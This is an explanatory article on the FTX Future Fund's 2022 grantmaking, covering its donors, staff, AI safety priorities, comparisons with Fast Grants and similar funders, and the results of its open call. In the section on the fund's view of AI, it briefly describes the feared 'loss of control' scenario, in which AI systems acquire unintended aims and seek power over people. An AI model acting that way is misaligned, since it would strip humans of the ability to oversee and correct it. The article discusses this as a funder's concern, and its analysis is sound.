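# The FTX Future Fund's grantmaking model and its AI safety grants in 2022

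## What the Future Fund was, who ran it and what it wanted to fund

The Future Fund was a philanthropic fund that made grants and investments intended to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It opened on 28 February 2022 as part of the FTX Foundation, a charitable organization funded mostly by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It planned to distribute at least $100 million in its first year, and the safe development of artificial intelligence was one of its main causes. The fund ended in November 2022, when FTX failed and the fund's staff resigned. It was separate from the Long-Term Future Fund, an older and smaller grantmaker in the same community.

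### FTX and the donors

A cryptocurrency exchange is a marketplace where customers deposit money, trade digital currencies with one another and pay the exchange a fee on their trades. Bankman-Fried founded FTX with Gary Wang in 2019, two years after starting Alameda Research, a firm that traded cryptocurrencies on its own account. When the Future Fund opened, he was 29 and worth $22.5 billion, according to *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M*, a report from the cryptocurrency news site Blockworks.

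In its launch post, the Future Fund (2022) traced this money to Bankman-Fried's decision at age 20 to "earn to give". Someone who earns to give takes a job because it pays well and donates a large part of the pay, on the theory that the donations will do more good than they could do by working for a charity directly. Bankman-Fried worked as a trader before building FTX, and he told an interviewer that he had wanted to get rich in order to give the money away.

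Three other people made major contributions to the FTX Foundation. Blockworks listed Caroline Ellison as co-chief executive of Alameda, Wang as FTX's chief technology officer and Nishad Singh as its head of engineering. The foundation's four main donors therefore all held senior posts at two linked companies. Having four donors offered little more protection than having one, since whatever ruined FTX would ruin all of them.

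The sums were also much larger than anything Bankman-Fried had given before. Blockworks reported that he donated $50 million in 2021 and hoped to give $500 million in a later year. Compared with his 2021 donations, the fund's minimum for 2022 was twice as much, and the maximum it mentioned, $1 billion, was twenty times as much.

### Effective altruism, longtermism and AI safety

The fund came out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good with a given amount of money and time. Its early followers put much of their effort into global health, where donors can compare charities by their cost per life saved. Many later adopted longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists argue that if humanity survives for a long time, most of the people who will ever live have not been born yet,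 and that if those people's lives matter as much as ours, even a small reduction in the chance of a permanent catastrophe is worth a great deal. Bankman-Fried made the same argument in a tweet on the fund's launch, comparing the billions of people alive today with the trillions who could live good lives later.

One objection is that nobody can reliably predict an action's effects over centuries. A common longtermist reply is to concentrate on dangers that could arrive within decades and would be irreversible, such as an engineered pandemic or a badly designed AI system far more capable than people. Work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI is called AI safety. Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make systems pursue the aims their makers intended.

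Before 2022, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) was by far the largest funder of longtermist work. Its money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Smaller sums came from the Long-Term Future Fund and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, among others. Rhys Lindmark, whose organization was preparing its own application to the new fund, estimated in *FTX Future Fund and Longtermism* (2022) that Open Philanthropy supplied about 60 percent of all EA funding and that another 20 percent came through GiveWell, a charity evaluator that works mostly on global health.

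Longtermist causes took a modest share of this. Lindmark estimated that they received about 15 percent of Open Philanthropy's giving in 2021, and he assumed that all other donors together gave them a fifth as much as Open Philanthropy did. He also reported that Open Philanthropy planned to send GiveWell $300 million that year, which he took to be around half of Open Philanthropy's budget. These figures imply that longtermist causes received roughly $90 million from Open Philanthropy in 2021 and a bit under $110 million from all donors. Lindmark called his sums "napkin math", and the true total could easily be 50 percent higher. But if he was close, the Future Fund's minimum for 2022 would by itself have roughly doubled the money going to longtermist work.

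In a comment on the launch post, a reader asked what a second large funder would add, since Open Philanthropy already worked on many of the same problems and, as the reader understood it, had more money than good projects to spend it on. Nick Beckstead, who ran the new fund, accepted most of this premise. He called the fund's work "highly continuous" with Open Philanthropy's and described the two worldviews as very similar. He hoped to add new ways of finding projects, which might bring in some that would not otherwise have started, and he agreed with another commenter that more grantmaking capacity would help in any case.

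### The launch and the terms on offer

The Future Fund announced that it would distribute at least $100 million in 2022 and that "in principle" it could deploy up to $1 billion, depending on how many outstanding opportunities it found. Most foundations start from a budget and ration it among applicants, but the Future Fund's team apparently expected money to be plentiful and good projects to be scarce.

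The Future Fund's team was "particularly keen" on what it called massively scalable projects, meaning projects that could grow to use tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year productively. Few charities of any sort can do that, and hardly any longtermist organization came close at the time. The application form asked how much money a project could plausibly use each year at its maximum scale, and at least one applicant asked what the question meant.

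Nonprofits and companies could both apply, and requests had no upper limit. The Future Fund always spoke of "grants and investments" because it would expect equity from a company doing something profitable, as Beckstead told one reader. (Bankman-Fried's much larger investment in the AI company Anthropic was separate from the fund.) The team promised quick replies and asked only for the information it needed. The fund also said on its website that it would not "micromanage" the people it paid.

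### Who ran it

The launch post named Beckstead as chief executive and Leopold Aschenbrenner, Will MacAskill and Ketan Ramakrishnan as the other three team members. The EA Forum's *Future Fund* (2022), a reference page on the movement's main discussion site, lists Avital Balwit as a fifth.

Beckstead was the experienced grantmaker, having spent some seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he worked on much of its longtermist giving. Before that, he had written a doctoral thesis in philosophy at Rutgers on the overwhelming importance of the far future and done research at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. His background largely explains why the Future Fund and Open Philanthropy thought alike. MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, was one of the founders of effective altruism. He had helped start Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to charity, and 80,000 Hours,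 which gives career advice, and in 2022 he was about to publish a popular book on longtermism. He had known Bankman-Fried since Bankman-Fried was a student and had introduced him to the idea of earning to give.

Aschenbrenner was far younger. He had graduated from Columbia University the year before, at 19, and had written a paper on how economic growth affects the risk of human extinction. *Announcing the Future Fund*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called him "a driving force" behind the fund and noted that he had won a grant from Emergent Ventures, a program that makes quick grants to promising people, many of them young. Ramakrishnan had trained in philosophy and law. Balwit had been a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute.

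The Future Fund's four-person team would have to place $25 million per person to give away $100 million, or $250 million per person to give away $1 billion, and two months of the year had already passed. The Future Fund stated that it had no dedicated program officers in any of its areas, whereas large foundations usually divide the work by subject among program officers who spend years getting to know one field. It explained that the team did not yet know how many good ideas each area would yield and wanted to find out before specializing.

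One commenter on the launch post warned that such a small staff, judging many short proposals in a hurry, would rely too much on applicants' reputations. Well-known researchers at elite British and American institutions, and organizations already established in EA, would then have an edge over strangers with equally good plans. The commenter granted that this bias might be partly rational, since reputation carries some information. But the Future Fund had more to lose from it than most funders, because it hoped to discover people it had never heard of.

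Research offices at several University of California campuses commented on the same post to ask for the FTX Foundation's full legal name, address and proof of charitable status, which they needed to process a professor's application. The Irvine office said it could not confirm that the foundation was a tax-exempt charity under American law. The fund supplied a postal address in Berkeley. For university overheads, it adopted Open Philanthropy's cap of 10 percent of a project's direct costs.

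### The areas of interest

At its launch, the fund's website listed ten areas of interest, which BitDegree's *FTX Announced 1 Billion Future Fund for Startup Projects* gives in full. Artificial Intelligence, Biorisk and Recovery from Catastrophe, and Space Governance concerned particular dangers or frontiers. Two others were Economic Growth and Great Power Relations, which was about preventing war between the strongest states. Epistemic Institutions covered ways for a society to learn what is true and act on it, such as better forecasting, and Values and Reflective Processes concerned how a society decides what it should want. Empowering Exceptional People, Effective Altruism, and Research That Can Help Us Improve would fund talented people, the effective altruism movement, and studies that might guide later grants.

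The list was broad enough to include nearly any ambitious public project. Beckstead told a reader that the areas were in no order of priority and that the team disagreed about what the order should be. The same reader had noted that growth was an unusual cause for a longtermist funder, since most of the movement preferred to work against specific threats. Beckstead replied that the fund had "a more robust interest" in neglected existential risks such as AI and biological dangers, but that growth also looked good from a longtermist point of view and he wanted to see what people would propose. The list did not include animal welfare. The fund counted animals as beings whose interests matter, but it would pay for work on their behalf only when it saw a good case that the work was among the best ways to improve the long-term future.

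### What the fund thought about AI

On its areas-of-interest page, the fund called AI the development "most likely to dramatically alter the trajectory of humanity this century". It named four problems that existing systems already posed: transparency, interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), algorithmic bias, and robustness (behaving reliably in unfamiliar conditions). Beckstead reproduced this passage in September 2022, when he announced an essay contest on AI.

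The page then discussed future AI systems, which might automate scientific and technological discovery. The fund thought this could push economic growth well above 10 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent for the world economy in recent decades. Such growth could do a great deal to end poverty and disease, but it could also bring two new problems. The first, which the fund called loss of control, is that AI systems acquire aims nobody wanted and seek power in pursuit of them, until people have lost most or all of their influence over the future. The second, which it called concentration of power, is that a company or government with a large lead in AI harms everyone else, using systems that may work exactly as their owners wish.

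Loss of control and concentration of power call for different kinds of work. A reliable way to make an AI system follow instructions would help with loss of control, but it would do nothing about concentration of power and might make it worse, because a tyrant also wants a system that obeys. Concentration of power is a problem for law, policy and the governance of AI companies. Because the fund named both fears, it had reason to pay for both technical alignment research and governance work. It did not commit to a particular research agenda in either area, and with no AI specialist on staff, it relied on applicants and outside advisers to suggest one. Academic research was eligible, and so were individuals who wanted to leave their jobs and retrain. The fund's website listed fellowships, teaching buyouts and higher pay as ways to bring such people in.

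Beckstead put the chance of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that could cheaply take over all human jobs) at 20 percent by the start of 2043 and 60 percent by 2100. If it arrived by 2070, he saw a 15 percent chance that loss of control would lead to human extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential. He said he would be willing to bet at these odds but claimed no detailed model behind them, and he noted that they did not necessarily represent the views of his colleagues or the donors. He wrote that the fund's interest in AI rested on hard judgment calls that outsiders had not scrutinized enough, and he took seriously the possibility that the whole concern was "a misguided sideshow".

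### Testing ways to give money away

The team described its main goal for 2022 as "bold and decisive tests of highly scalable funding models". A funding model here means a procedure for finding projects and choosing among them. It is scalable if good giving can grow tenfold without a tenfold increase in staff hours. Scaling was the main practical problem for a fund with four employees and possibly a billion dollars to give, and the team chose to start with methods that could "produce a lot of output with limited time investment from us, if they work".

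Three of the methods let people outside the fund do much of the searching. An open call, running until 21 March, would invite anyone to apply, guided by a published list of project ideas. A regranting program would give discretionary budgets to outside people, called regrantors, who might know of projects the staff did not. The Future Fund described this program as very much an experiment and expected that it could cause problems. It hoped to limit them by choosing regrantors carefully and screening their proposals for risks and conflicts of interest. Later in the year, the fund would offer large prizes to anyone who produced a result it wanted. The team liked these decentralized approaches partly because they let other people cover its blind spots.

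The fourth idea was for the fund to decide which organizations ought to exist and recruit founders to build them, rather than wait for proposals. It would do this through workshops, direct headhunting or incubation in its own offices. Such work takes a lot of staff time per project, and the team admitted that it might first have to choose a few priorities, a choice that its broad approach let it put off. The Future Fund still wrote that recruiting founders "could well end up being our main focus for the year", though it described its plans for doing so as being at an early stage.

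The fund had reason to be bold because a timid trial teaches little. If a fund offers small sums through a slow process and gets dull applications, it cannot tell whether the method is bad or whether good applicants decided the offer was not worth their trouble. Offering large sums and quick answers rules out the second explanation. The team therefore treated speed as part of the experiment as well as a service to applicants. It said in advance that it would continue or expand methods that worked, and that failure would be a reason to try something entirely different. If the decentralized methods failed as a group, the fund would probably take more of the initiative itself.

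The announcement did not specify what would count as working. A fund can learn within months how many proposals arrive, how long decisions take and whether the staff like what they see, so a one-year test can settle those questions. The tests could also show that a method moved a lot of money with little staff time. They were much less suited to showing that the money did good, because it is much harder to observe whether a grant has made a catastrophe less likely. For most of the causes on the fund's list, finding out would take many years, if it was possible at all.

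## Fast Grants and other quick funders before 2022

Several funders had already tried to give money away quickly with very few staff. The best known was Fast Grants, a fund for COVID-19 research that Tyler Cowen, Patrick Collison and Patrick Hsu started in April 2020. Cowen is an economist at George Mason University, Collison runs the payments company Stripe, and Hsu is a bioengineer at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2020 they raised over $50 million and made more than 260 grants, with four part-time staff.

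### How Fast Grants worked

The idea for Fast Grants came out of a five-minute call between Collison and Cowen in March 2020, according to Fortune (2023). Laboratories were locking down, and scientists who wanted to work on the new virus were waiting to hear whether they could spend their existing federal grants on it. Collison and Cowen thought the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, was moving too slowly.

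Fast Grants launched about ten days after its founders had the idea. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, handled the money because it already ran Emergent Ventures, another grant program of Tyler Cowen's. Fast Grants offered $10,000 to $500,000 per project from a pool of just over $10 million and promised decisions in under 48 hours, according to the launch notice on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, *Fast Grants against Covid-19, an extension of Emergent Ventures* (2020).

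The application form took less than half an hour to fill in. According to Fast Grants' *Fast Funding for COVID-19 Science* page, applicants had to run a laboratory or research program at an academic institution, be working already on something that could help with the pandemic within six months, and need more money to finish it. The form opened on 7 April, but Business Insider India (2020) reported that the first awards would not be made until 12 April so that the reviewers could calibrate their judgments. The earliest applicants may therefore have waited five days rather than two.

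The founders expected a few hundred applications at most. *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), their own review, published by the venture capital firm a16z, reports 4,000 serious applications in the first week and more than 6,000 in all. Twenty reviewers, most of them early in their careers at leading universities and laboratories, read the proposals using software the team had written for assigning and scoring them. At least three reviewers assessed every funded project, but they did not have to agree, because the founders were looking for projects that one or two reviewers strongly favored.

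Each reviewer spent perhaps 20 to 40 hours on the work, for a total of 400 to 800 hours on over 6,000 applications. That averages roughly four to eight minutes per application. Weak applications got less, since the winners had three readers each. The founders admitted that they had tried to spot promising work quickly "rather than to optimize for perfection or fairness". They doubted that more reviewing time would have changed many decisions, but reported no test of this.

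Winners had few obligations. They had to send a monthly update, which could be a single paragraph, and post their papers as preprints. They could move the money to a different project as long as it concerned COVID-19.

Fast Grants had made over 100 grants totaling $18 million a little more than two weeks after its founders had the idea, according to Marginal Revolution's *Fast Grants update* (2020). When the founders opened a second call in July, they extended the promised response time from 48 hours to 14 days. They explained that many of the obvious projects were already under way and that the science had advanced enough to make closer study of proposals worth the time. The program continued at a smaller scale after 2020. Late in 2021 it received nearly $7 million in new donations and gave nearly $4 million of that to two universities working on a vaccine against all coronaviruses, according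 to George Mason University's *Fast Grants to aid in the development of a pan-coronavirus vaccine* (2021).

### The argument for speed

Scientists who apply for ordinary grants lose time both waiting for the money and writing the applications. *Rapid, responsive, relevant (R3) research*, a 2013 article on health research, put the interval between applying to the NIH and receiving money at 9 to 11 months, or up to two years if the first application failed and the scientist revised it. In a survey of Fast Grants recipients, 57 percent told the founders that they spent more than a quarter of their time on grant applications.

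A funder can shorten its application form without making decisions faster, and vice versa. A short form saves scientists' time whether or not there is a pandemic, while a fast decision matters most when the research is quickly losing value. Someone who applied for money in April 2020 and waited nine months would have heard back after the first COVID-19 vaccines were in use.

The founders also objected to review by committee. NIH applications pass through several stages of review that rely heavily on consensus, which the founders argued favors safe projects and older scientists. Of the recipients they surveyed, 78 percent said they would change their research program "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding freely, and 44 percent said they would pursue more hypotheses that other people considered unlikely. These answers don't show that the freer research would be better. Most unlikely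 hypotheses are wrong, so a funder has to hope that the few correct ones are valuable enough to make up for the rest.

Nadia Asparouhova, a writer who studies technology philanthropy, describes the alternative to consensus as a "champion" model, in which a project gets money if one reviewer strongly supports it, even if the others are indifferent. Asparouhova (2023), in *Early stage funding markets for science*, found that several quick funders used some version of this model. It suits early ideas, which rarely win over a whole panel.

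Public agencies had sometimes made grants quickly too. During the 2003 SARS outbreak, Canada's health research agency approved four projects within ten days of submission. The US National Science Foundation made nearly 5,000 small exploratory grants between 1990 and 2006, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Britain's public funders ran a rolling COVID-19 call from March to June 2020 with a ten-day target, and made 52 awards worth about £46 million from some 650 applications. *How COVID-19 has changed medical research funding*, an account by people who ran that call, says it put considerable strain on their staff. Fast Grants was able to handle about nine times as many applications over its life largely because its reviewers spent so little time on most of them.

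InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles nonprofits and funders, reports that several research scientists, some of them infectious disease specialists, doubted that such hasty review could produce well-built studies. The founders had expected to find good work mainly outside the most famous universities, and their scoring gave no formal weight to an applicant's institution, but a large fraction of the grants still went to the top twenty universities. They took this as evidence that even elite scientists were short of money, and many of the winners did have little or no other funding when they applied. But reviewers with only a few minutes per proposal may also have favored familiar names without meaning to, and the figures are consistent with either explanation.

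### What the founders' survey can and cannot tell

The founders also asked recipients how much the grant had accelerated their work. About 32 percent answered "a few months", which was roughly what the founders had hoped for. Another 64 percent said the work would not have happened without the grant. The review does not give the number of respondents or the response rate, so the answers could cover most of the 260 grants or come from only a few dozen recipients who were well disposed toward the program.

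Even a full response would leave a problem, because the founders surveyed only grantees. Grantees have reason to be grateful and may hope for another grant, so they may be reluctant to tell a donor that the work would have happened anyway. Even honest grantees, who know they had no other money when Fast Grants paid them, have to guess what another funder would have decided three months later. The founders acknowledged that most recipients might have found the money eventually.

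The 64 percent is harder to interpret because Fast Grants accepted only scientists who were already working on their projects. Respondents may have meant that they could not have finished without the grant, or that they would have done a much smaller version. The question, as the founders report it, does not distinguish these cases from projects that would never have existed.

Fast Grants turned down well over 5,000 applications, and some must have only narrowly missed. For a better test, the founders could have asked those near-miss applicants a year later whether they had gone ahead and who had funded them. If most had found other funding within a few months, Fast Grants had mainly helped projects start sooner. If most had given up, the 64 percent figure would look believable.

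The work the grants paid for is stronger evidence that they were useful, though it does not show what would have happened without them. A funded team at Yale showed that saliva tests could work as well as nasal swabs. Sequencing laboratories with Fast Grants money helped increase American tracking of new variants roughly sixfold around the start of 2021. Quick funding did not help where the delay had other causes. Fast Grants paid for a number of trials of existing drugs, but very few took place in the United States, typically because university ethics boards and similar bodies were slow to approve them.

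The founders thought that Fast Grants had not changed the vaccine timeline, which mattered most, but had accelerated "some quite important work" by perhaps six months. Their examples make that plausible, and it would be good value at $50 million.

### Emergent Ventures, ACX Grants and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Emergent Ventures, the parent of Fast Grants, began in 2018 with $1 million from the foundation of the investor Peter Thiel. The Mercatus Center's *Mercatus’ Emergent Ventures Launches Fast Grants to Fight COVID-19* calls it a fellowship and grant program for social entrepreneurs, and in practice it backs people of many ages with many kinds of plans. It is fast because it has one main judge, Cowen, who oversees the applications and chooses the winners himself alongside his other work, so no committee has to meet. The drawback is that the program depends on his taste and on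 who has heard of him. In 2020 it added a branch for India, with the economist Shruti Rajagopalan as judge.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, announced ACX Grants in late 2021, saying he would give away $250,000 of his own money with as little paperwork as possible. Other donors sent him another $1.3 million without being asked. He made grants of $1,000 to $150,000, consulted outside experts, and gave strong enthusiasm more weight than general doubt. For example, he funded a biochemist who wanted to automate the testing of the fluids in which laboratories grow cells. Several of his biologist reviewers were unsure that anybody else would use the result but badly wanted it for themselves. The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organizations, helped manage and distribute the funds, so Alexander did not have to set up a charity.

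The Survival and Flourishing Fund, funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn, was closest to the Future Fund in the causes it supported. Its main method, the S-process, combines several people's judgments but is not quick. Evaluators estimate how much good additional money would do at each organization, since a small group may need the first $100,000 far more than the fifth. An algorithm turns these estimates into proposed grants, which the evaluators then meet to discuss.

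To make grants faster, the fund announced a second program, Speculation Grants, in early 2022. It gave selected outsiders a budget of typically $200,000 each to recommend grants from, then used the slower S-process to judge how well they had done. Recommenders with good records could in principle receive larger budgets.

### What the Future Fund took from them

Fast Grants is the clearest documented influence on the Future Fund, though a narrow one. Asparouhova, who interviewed funders and administrators for her study in 2022, writes that the Future Fund "cites Fast Grants as inspiration for its short application cycles", but adds that the fund was not explicitly a rapid grant program. The Future Fund aimed to answer open-call applicants within 14 days, the same limit Fast Grants had set for its second call, but two weeks is a natural enough choice that the match is weak evidence of influence.

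The Future Fund had a personal connection to Emergent Ventures through Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former Emergent Ventures grantee. Cowen singled out the regranting program as notable in his post on the Future Fund's launch. The people involved therefore knew one another's work, which makes influence likely but does not show which features, if any, the Future Fund copied.

Regranting closely resembles Speculation Grants, since both programs gave budgets to outsiders and reviewed what they proposed. It also resembles venture capital scout programs. In 2009, the technology investor Sequoia Capital began giving scouts $100,000 each to invest, and they backed 230 companies in ten years. But the FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022) names no earlier funder as the program's model. Asparouhova dates both Regranting and Speculation Grants to early 2022, so either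 team may have developed the idea independently.

Fast Grants capped university overheads at 10 percent, as the Future Fund did, but it credited its cap to the Gates Foundation rather than to Open Philanthropy. Anyone comparing the two sets of rules without knowing this would probably have concluded that the Future Fund had copied Fast Grants, so such similarities are easy to overinterpret.

### From a pandemic to AI safety

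Fast Grants was unusually well placed to judge proposals quickly because it dealt with one disease, and experts in virology and immunology could tell fairly easily whether a proposal made sense. The founders said they had "picked the most obvious bets", and they did not recommend a 48-hour turnaround for all circumstances. They later switched to 14 days themselves, which suggests that the case for 48 hours was strongest for about three months, even in an emergency.

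In *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results*, the Canadian research policy news service Research Money quotes Cowen as saying that science funding can be "better and faster in times of emergency". The Federation of American Scientists went further in *Enabling Faster Funding Timelines in the National Institutes of Health*, arguing that the NIH should make fast programs permanent because other medical crises deserve the same urgency. *Fast Grants in a time of pandemic*, a 2021 post on the blog New Savanna, argued that judging projects aimed at one set goal is very different from judging innovation of every kind, which is a difficulty for anyone extending the method. The Future Fund had ten areas of interest, so its task was much closer to the second kind.

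Even on its own, AI safety was a hard case for fast funding. Researchers disagreed about which approaches to alignment were promising, and no trial could settle the matter in six months. They worried most about systems that did not exist yet. Even Nick Beckstead thought that artificial general intelligence would probably not arrive before 2043. On that timeline, delaying a typical research project by a few months does far less harm than it did in April 2020.

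Some decisions about AI safety were still urgent because applicants had their own deadlines, even when the problem itself had none. A graduate with a job offer elsewhere cannot wait nine months to learn whether a research grant will come through. Short application forms were also useful, since a small field loses a lot when its few experienced people spend weeks writing proposals. These are good reasons for a funder to answer within weeks, but they do not show that it can choose well after only a few minutes of review.

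Slow results also weaken the champion model. Asparouhova notes that champions stake their reputations, and that a funder will give less weight to someone who makes several bad bets in a row. This works only if the funder learns which bets were bad. A reviewer who backs a saliva test soon finds out whether it detects the virus, but one who backs a mistaken theory of alignment may keep a good reputation for a decade. In July 2022, four months after the launch, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Future Fund June 2022 Update* that it was still "too early to tell" whether the projects that regrantors had started would go in a good direction.

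The risk of harm also differs. A poor laboratory study of COVID-19 mostly wasted its budget, and an ethics board had to approve anything involving patients. Some AI safety research can also make AI systems more capable, which a funder worried about AI might regret paying for. One enthusiastic reviewer is a reasonable standard when the worst outcome is a wasted grant, but somebody needs to look for objections to a project that could do harm.

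Fast Grants could leave part of the checking to universities, which employed the applicants, kept the accounts and ran the ethics boards that its founders found slow. Many of the Future Fund's applicants later had no such institution behind them, so its staff had to do more of the checking themselves in about the same time.

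## The open call for applications and the list of project ideas

The open call ran from 28 February to 21 March 2022 and was the fund's first public test of a grantmaking method. Applicants with no project of their own could choose an idea from the fund's published list. The fund received over 1,700 applications and accepted 69, for about $27 million in total. By the start of July, the team had concluded that the call had gone somewhat worse than expected.

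### The list of project ideas

Each entry on the list was a short paragraph describing a problem and an organization or product that might help with it. The Future Fund printed one entry in full as an example, a proposal for an "early detection center" for pandemics. The center would collect samples from wastewater or travelers and sequence all the genetic material in them to detect new pathogens, whereas most existing systems look for known ones. The entry left the founder, budget and location for the applicant to supply.

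The list also included alternative voting systems, a stronger Biological Weapons Convention (the treaty that bans such weapons), a search for talented young people, and surveys of what academics in each field believe ("expert polling for everything").

In March the fund chose three AI ideas from a public competition. Elizabeth Barnes proposed a company that would supply alignment researchers with high-quality human data. Many alignment methods depend on people making careful judgments, such as whether a criticism of an argument is sound, and some research teams were managing their own contractors because commercial suppliers did not fully meet their needs. Barnes also argued that easier access to good human data would give AI companies more reason to improve their products by aligning them better, and less reason to do it by adding computing power. Marc-Everin Carauleanu suggested an organization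 that would provide training data for any promising alignment proposal. He hoped it could do for alignment what ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures, had done for computer vision. Mark Xu wanted detailed, realistic stories of how the present might turn into a world with very advanced technology, because they might help readers feel the importance of the coming decades as well as understand it.

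The fund did not explain how carefully it had compared the ideas on its list. A commenter who led research on new charity ideas at Charity Entrepreneurship, an organization that helps people start charities, asked whether the fund thought they were among the best 100 longtermist projects or only among the best 10,000. The commenter guessed the top 2,500, and gave the example that voting seemed to be about 1 percent of the process by which a society makes policy, so better voting systems were unlikely to be the most useful reform. Another commenter replied that the very best ideas might be "like 10 extremely similar AI alignment proposals", so any list would include some weaker ideas for the sake of variety. That is a fair defense of the list as a source of inspiration, but it offers less reassurance to someone deciding whether to spend several years on one of the ideas.

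### The competition for new ideas

The fund announced the competition on the same day as the open call. It offered $5,000 for each new idea it liked enough to add to the list, and more in exceptional cases. Entrants had one week, until 7 March, to post their ideas on the EA Forum or send them through a private form.

*Awards for the Future Fund's Project Ideas Competition* (Beckstead, 2022) reports close to 1,000 entries, about twice as many as the team had expected. The fund promised $5,000 to each of six winners, another $5,000 to Fin Moorhouse for a long list of projects that did not suit the website's format, and $1,000 to each of fifteen honorable mentions. The total was $50,000, or around $50 per entry.

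Besides the three AI ideas, the winners were a support organization for independent researchers, a service to translate writing on effective altruism, and rules that would let medical regulators relax their usual standards during a biological catastrophe. The honorable mentions included payment and legal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, and software that would let outside researchers study a powerful AI model without making it easy to misuse or leak. Another was a proposal to check, years later, which longtermist grants had turned out well. Its author pointed out that longtermist funders were giving away over $100 million a year but spending very little of it reviewing past decisions.

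The team had guessed that it would add five to ten ideas to the website, and the number of winners was in line with that. The quality was more disappointing. No entry seemed good enough to earn more than $5,000, and the team already knew most of the ideas it liked. The entries were mainly useful because they sometimes reminded the staff of a project they had forgotten or explained one clearly. Beckstead found this somewhat surprising. It would be less surprising if most entrants came from the EA Forum, where people had been discussing the same problems as the fund's staff for years. A one-week contest also favors people who already have an idea.

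Some entrants were unhappy with the small number of prizes. Greg Colbourn compared the results with Forum readers' votes and found that none of the publicly posted winners was among the 75 most popular entries. He acknowledged that the votes were a poor measure of quality, partly because early entries had more time to receive votes.

Beckstead announced the winners on 24 March, three days after the open call closed. Applicants could read the publicly posted entries before then but could not know which ones the fund wanted, so the competition did little to steer the call. The fund later discontinued the competition, along with its public forms for recommending grants and prizes, because they had produced less useful information than the team had hoped.

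### Applying for money

Applicants filled in an online form with a short description of the project and answers to a few questions, including one about the most impressive thing they had ever done. Anyone starting a new organization, especially one less than 12 months old, also had to link to a one-minute video that followed the guidelines of Y Combinator, a startup investor. People could submit several proposals. The fund did not accept requests for less than $100,000, which it said would keep its staff focused.

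According to the cryptocurrency news site CryptoPotato, the fund told applicants on its website that it was fine if their project would "probably fail", as long as success would be valuable enough.

The 10 percent cap on overheads was a serious restriction for universities, which normally add a charge to each research grant for buildings and administration. One commenter on the launch post put the usual rates at 25 to 40 percent or higher. On a project with $100,000 of direct costs, a university could charge the Future Fund $10,000 where it might have charged another donor $40,000. The commenter was fairly sure, but not certain, that universities tend to accept a lower rate if the funder has published it as a general policy.

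This was why the University of California, Irvine wanted proof of the foundation's charitable status. Without it, the campus could not accept the cap and would have to charge its full federally approved rate. An administrator at the Santa Cruz campus asked for the foundation's details twice. Beckstead told another applicant on the Future Fund's launch post that the money could come from the foundation itself, from a board member's donor-advised fund (a charitable account from which a donor recommends grants), or, for an investment, from some other entity. The fund could choose whichever source was suitable, but a university needs to enter one legal name in its database before it can accept a grant.

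The form also had smaller problems. It wrongly rejected some answers as too long, and some institutions' security settings blocked it because it allowed file uploads. The fund advised people at those institutions to use a different Google account.

### How the fund reviewed the applications

In May, Beckstead (2022) explained in *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking* that two people reviewed every application. The first reviewer scored it out of ten. A score of at least 4 meant that funding was plausible, and at least 6 meant that the proposal deserved fairly close consideration. For most of the applications it funded, the fund consulted two or more additional experts in the subject. It had over a dozen outside advisers, and Open Philanthropy's staff were especially helpful.

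A typical grant then had to pass several checks. A staff member looked for warning signs, such as legal risks, bad publicity, interference with other funders' work or harm to the EA community. Another staff member had to endorse the grant, and someone gave an independent final approval. Beckstead described these steps because some people in the movement thought the fund approved almost anything.

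The team explicitly estimated costs and benefits for only a minority of decisions, usually when members disagreed about a large grant or about whether to fund an area at all. Otherwise, Beckstead wrote, it gave most weight to whether the applicant was working on a key problem, how concrete and promising the plans were, and how quickly the budget could reasonably grow. He had rough figures in mind for the size of each major risk to humanity but had not written up a standard set. One commenter objected that critics would have to guess the fund's reasoning before they could argue with it.

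The fund aimed to decide on most proposals within 14 days. To read every application once in that time without help, each of its four staff members would have had to read about 30 a day. Outside reviewers and early applications made the task easier, but the schedule left little time for long investigations.

### From 1,700 applications to 69 grants

The fund accepted about 4 percent of applications. Beckstead and colleagues reported that 43 percent of applications scored at least 4 out of 10 with their first reviewers, and that the fund accepted 9 percent of those. Twenty percent scored at least 6, and the fund accepted 18 percent of those.

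Taking the total as 1,700, about 340 applications scored 6 or more, and 18 percent of 340 is about 61. About 731 scored 4 or more, and 9 percent of 731 is about 66. Subtracting gives the numbers for each range of scores:

| First reviewer's score | Applications | Funded | Share funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | about 340 | about 61 | 18% |
| 4 to just under 6 | about 390 | about 5 | about 1% |
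| Below 4 | about 970 | about 3 | under 1% |

The published percentages are rounded, so each count of funded applications could be off by a few, and the three with the lowest scores may not exist. But roughly 61 of the 69 successful applications must have scored 6 or more.

An application with a lower score therefore had very little chance. Even a high score was usually not enough, since the fund turned down about 280 of the 340 applications that reached 6. The staff recalled that they could quickly reject most proposals and approve the most obvious ones, but spent a lot of time debating borderline cases. They did not report how those cases had scored. If many scored between 4 and 6, the time spent debating them led to very few grants.

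The scores predicted the fund's decisions well, but this does not show that the reviewers could recognize good projects. Applications with low scores may have been rejected simply because nobody looked at them closely again. In a comment on the update, Parker Whitfill proposed waiting a few years and then comparing projects that had narrowly won funding with those that had narrowly missed it, a kind of follow-up that Fast Grants had also lacked. He also suggested making some of the decisions at random. The team was working on a standard way to estimate the value of its grants, but it announced no plan to track rejected applicants.

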